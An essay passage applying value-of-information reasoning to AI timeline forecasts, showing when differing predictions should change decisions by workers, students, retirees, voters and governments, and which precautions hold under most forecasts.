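The size of a disagreement between forecasters doesn't show whether it matters to the worker. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 40%, she has a reason to find out more, because the two forecasts call for different choices. If they say 30% and 60%, they are also 30 points apart, but she can start the course without resolving the disagreement because both forecasts support that choice.

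She can also estimate the value of finding out who is right. Suppose she thinks 10% and 40% are equally likely to be correct. Without more information, she should use the average, 25%, and retrain for an expected gain of $5,000. If she could find out which figure was correct, she would retrain only if it was 40%. She would then gain $14,000 half the time and nothing the other half, for an average of $7,000. Finding out is therefore worth at most $2,000 to her. If the two figures were 30% and 60%, it would be worth nothing, because she would retrain in either case.

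Forecasts about AI deserve a layperson's attention when the credible ones would lead that person to different choices and the likely gain from choosing better justifies the time spent investigating. By this rule, many people can ignore most news about when human-level AI will arrive, even if they believe it will be enormously important.

The sum leaves out several things that matter in practice:

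- **Retraining may fail.** If it has only a 50% chance of leading to a safe job, the expected saving halves to $30,000 and the threshold rises to one in three. Forecasts of 30% and 60% then call for different choices after all.
- **Timing matters.** A worker who loses her job next month can't finish the course first, while one who loses it in ten years may find that her new skills are out of date. Waiting a year may also provide better evidence.
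- **A dollar isn't worth the same to everyone.** A worker with no savings might lose her home if she lost $60,000, but she might also be unable to borrow $10,000.
- **Published forecasts rarely cover one person's job.** Most describe a whole occupation or country, so the worker must adjust them for what she knows about her employer.

### A student, an office worker, a retired person and a voter

A student has more reason than most people to look at forecasts, because a degree is expensive and hard to reverse. But a date for human-level AI may not help her choose between two office careers if AI would threaten both. She needs to know how their prospects differ, especially for beginners. Suppose she expects to earn $200,000 more over her career as a programmer than as a nurse if junior hiring recovers, and $200,000 less if it doesn't. If she cares only about money, she should choose nursing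 when the chance of a lasting slump is above 50%. Raising the forecast from 30% to 60% would therefore change her choice, but raising it from 10% to 40% would not. The reverse is true for the office worker. If she would much rather be a programmer, her threshold for choosing nursing would be higher.

The most useful evidence for a mid-career office worker is probably what he can observe himself. Learning that his employer has stopped replacing people who leave should affect his decision more than a forecast for the whole economy. He may also have a cheaper option than the one in the calculation. A $500 evening course would show whether he is suited to a new occupation before he spends $10,000 on it.

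Few of a retired person's decisions depend on these forecasts. She might want to check that her pension isn't invested too heavily in AI companies, but spreading investments is sensible whatever happens to AI. She can reasonably ignore monthly changes in predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. The forecasts matter more if a grandchild asks her for career advice, because an outdated assumption about which jobs are safe could do real damage.

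To apply the rule to voters, suppose that one vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding a state election, and that the better party's policy would save each of 100,000 displaced workers $10,000. The vote is worth one cent in expected savings to a voter who is one of those workers, but $1,000 to all of them together. A purely selfish voter therefore has almost no reason to study forecasts, but one who cares about other people may have good reason to spend an evening on them.

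That voter should focus on policies whose merits depend on the forecast. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, large majorities of both economists and the public supported retraining, although most of them didn't expect rapid progress. A voter who also supports retraining doesn't need a better forecast to do so. The case for taxing or slowing automation is more likely to depend on how quickly AI displaces people.

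### Precautions that do and don't depend on a date

Many precautions are worth taking under most forecasts, while others make sense only if AI advances quickly, or only if it advances slowly. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments separate the two kinds and state openly what each policy assumes, and individuals can do the same.

| Who | Worth doing under most forecasts | Depends on a date |
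|---|---|---|
| Student | Choose a course that allows a later change of subject | Leave university because AI will soon do the work |
| Office worker | Save several months' living costs and learn to use AI well | Stop paying into a pension because AI will soon transform the economy |
| Government | Employ people who can test AI systems and track their effects | Prepare help for workers only after many have lost their jobs |

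The last entry is easy to overlook, but a government that waits is betting that displacement will be slow enough for it to respond. Sarma and colleagues think governments can base the timing of extra help on observed job losses, but must build the means of delivering it beforehand. It can take years to pass the laws, set aside money for higher unemployment benefits and expand retraining programmes.

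Forecasts matter a great deal in deciding on precautions whose drawbacks are too serious to accept on the mere chance that short timelines are correct. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discusses several in *Import AI 405* (2025), including a requirement that outside organisations test AI models before release. He thinks people might want this if powerful AI and serious risks were imminent, but warns that it would be extremely costly, slow development and risk a political backlash.

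People who favour acting early often argue that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. That is plausible for expertise in testing AI, which remains useful if human-level AI arrives late. But Sarma and colleagues point out that the same argument could justify almost any amount of spending. Early regulation can also favour large companies that can afford to comply and deter other firms from attempting inventions, a loss nobody can measure.

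Preparing only for an early arrival has drawbacks too. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that delaying preparations for a later arrival sometimes means losing something. A college might need five years to recruit staff and build a good nursing course. If it spends those years on short courses for an AI transformation expected in 2028, and the transformation comes in 2040, it will have trained far fewer nurses than it could have.
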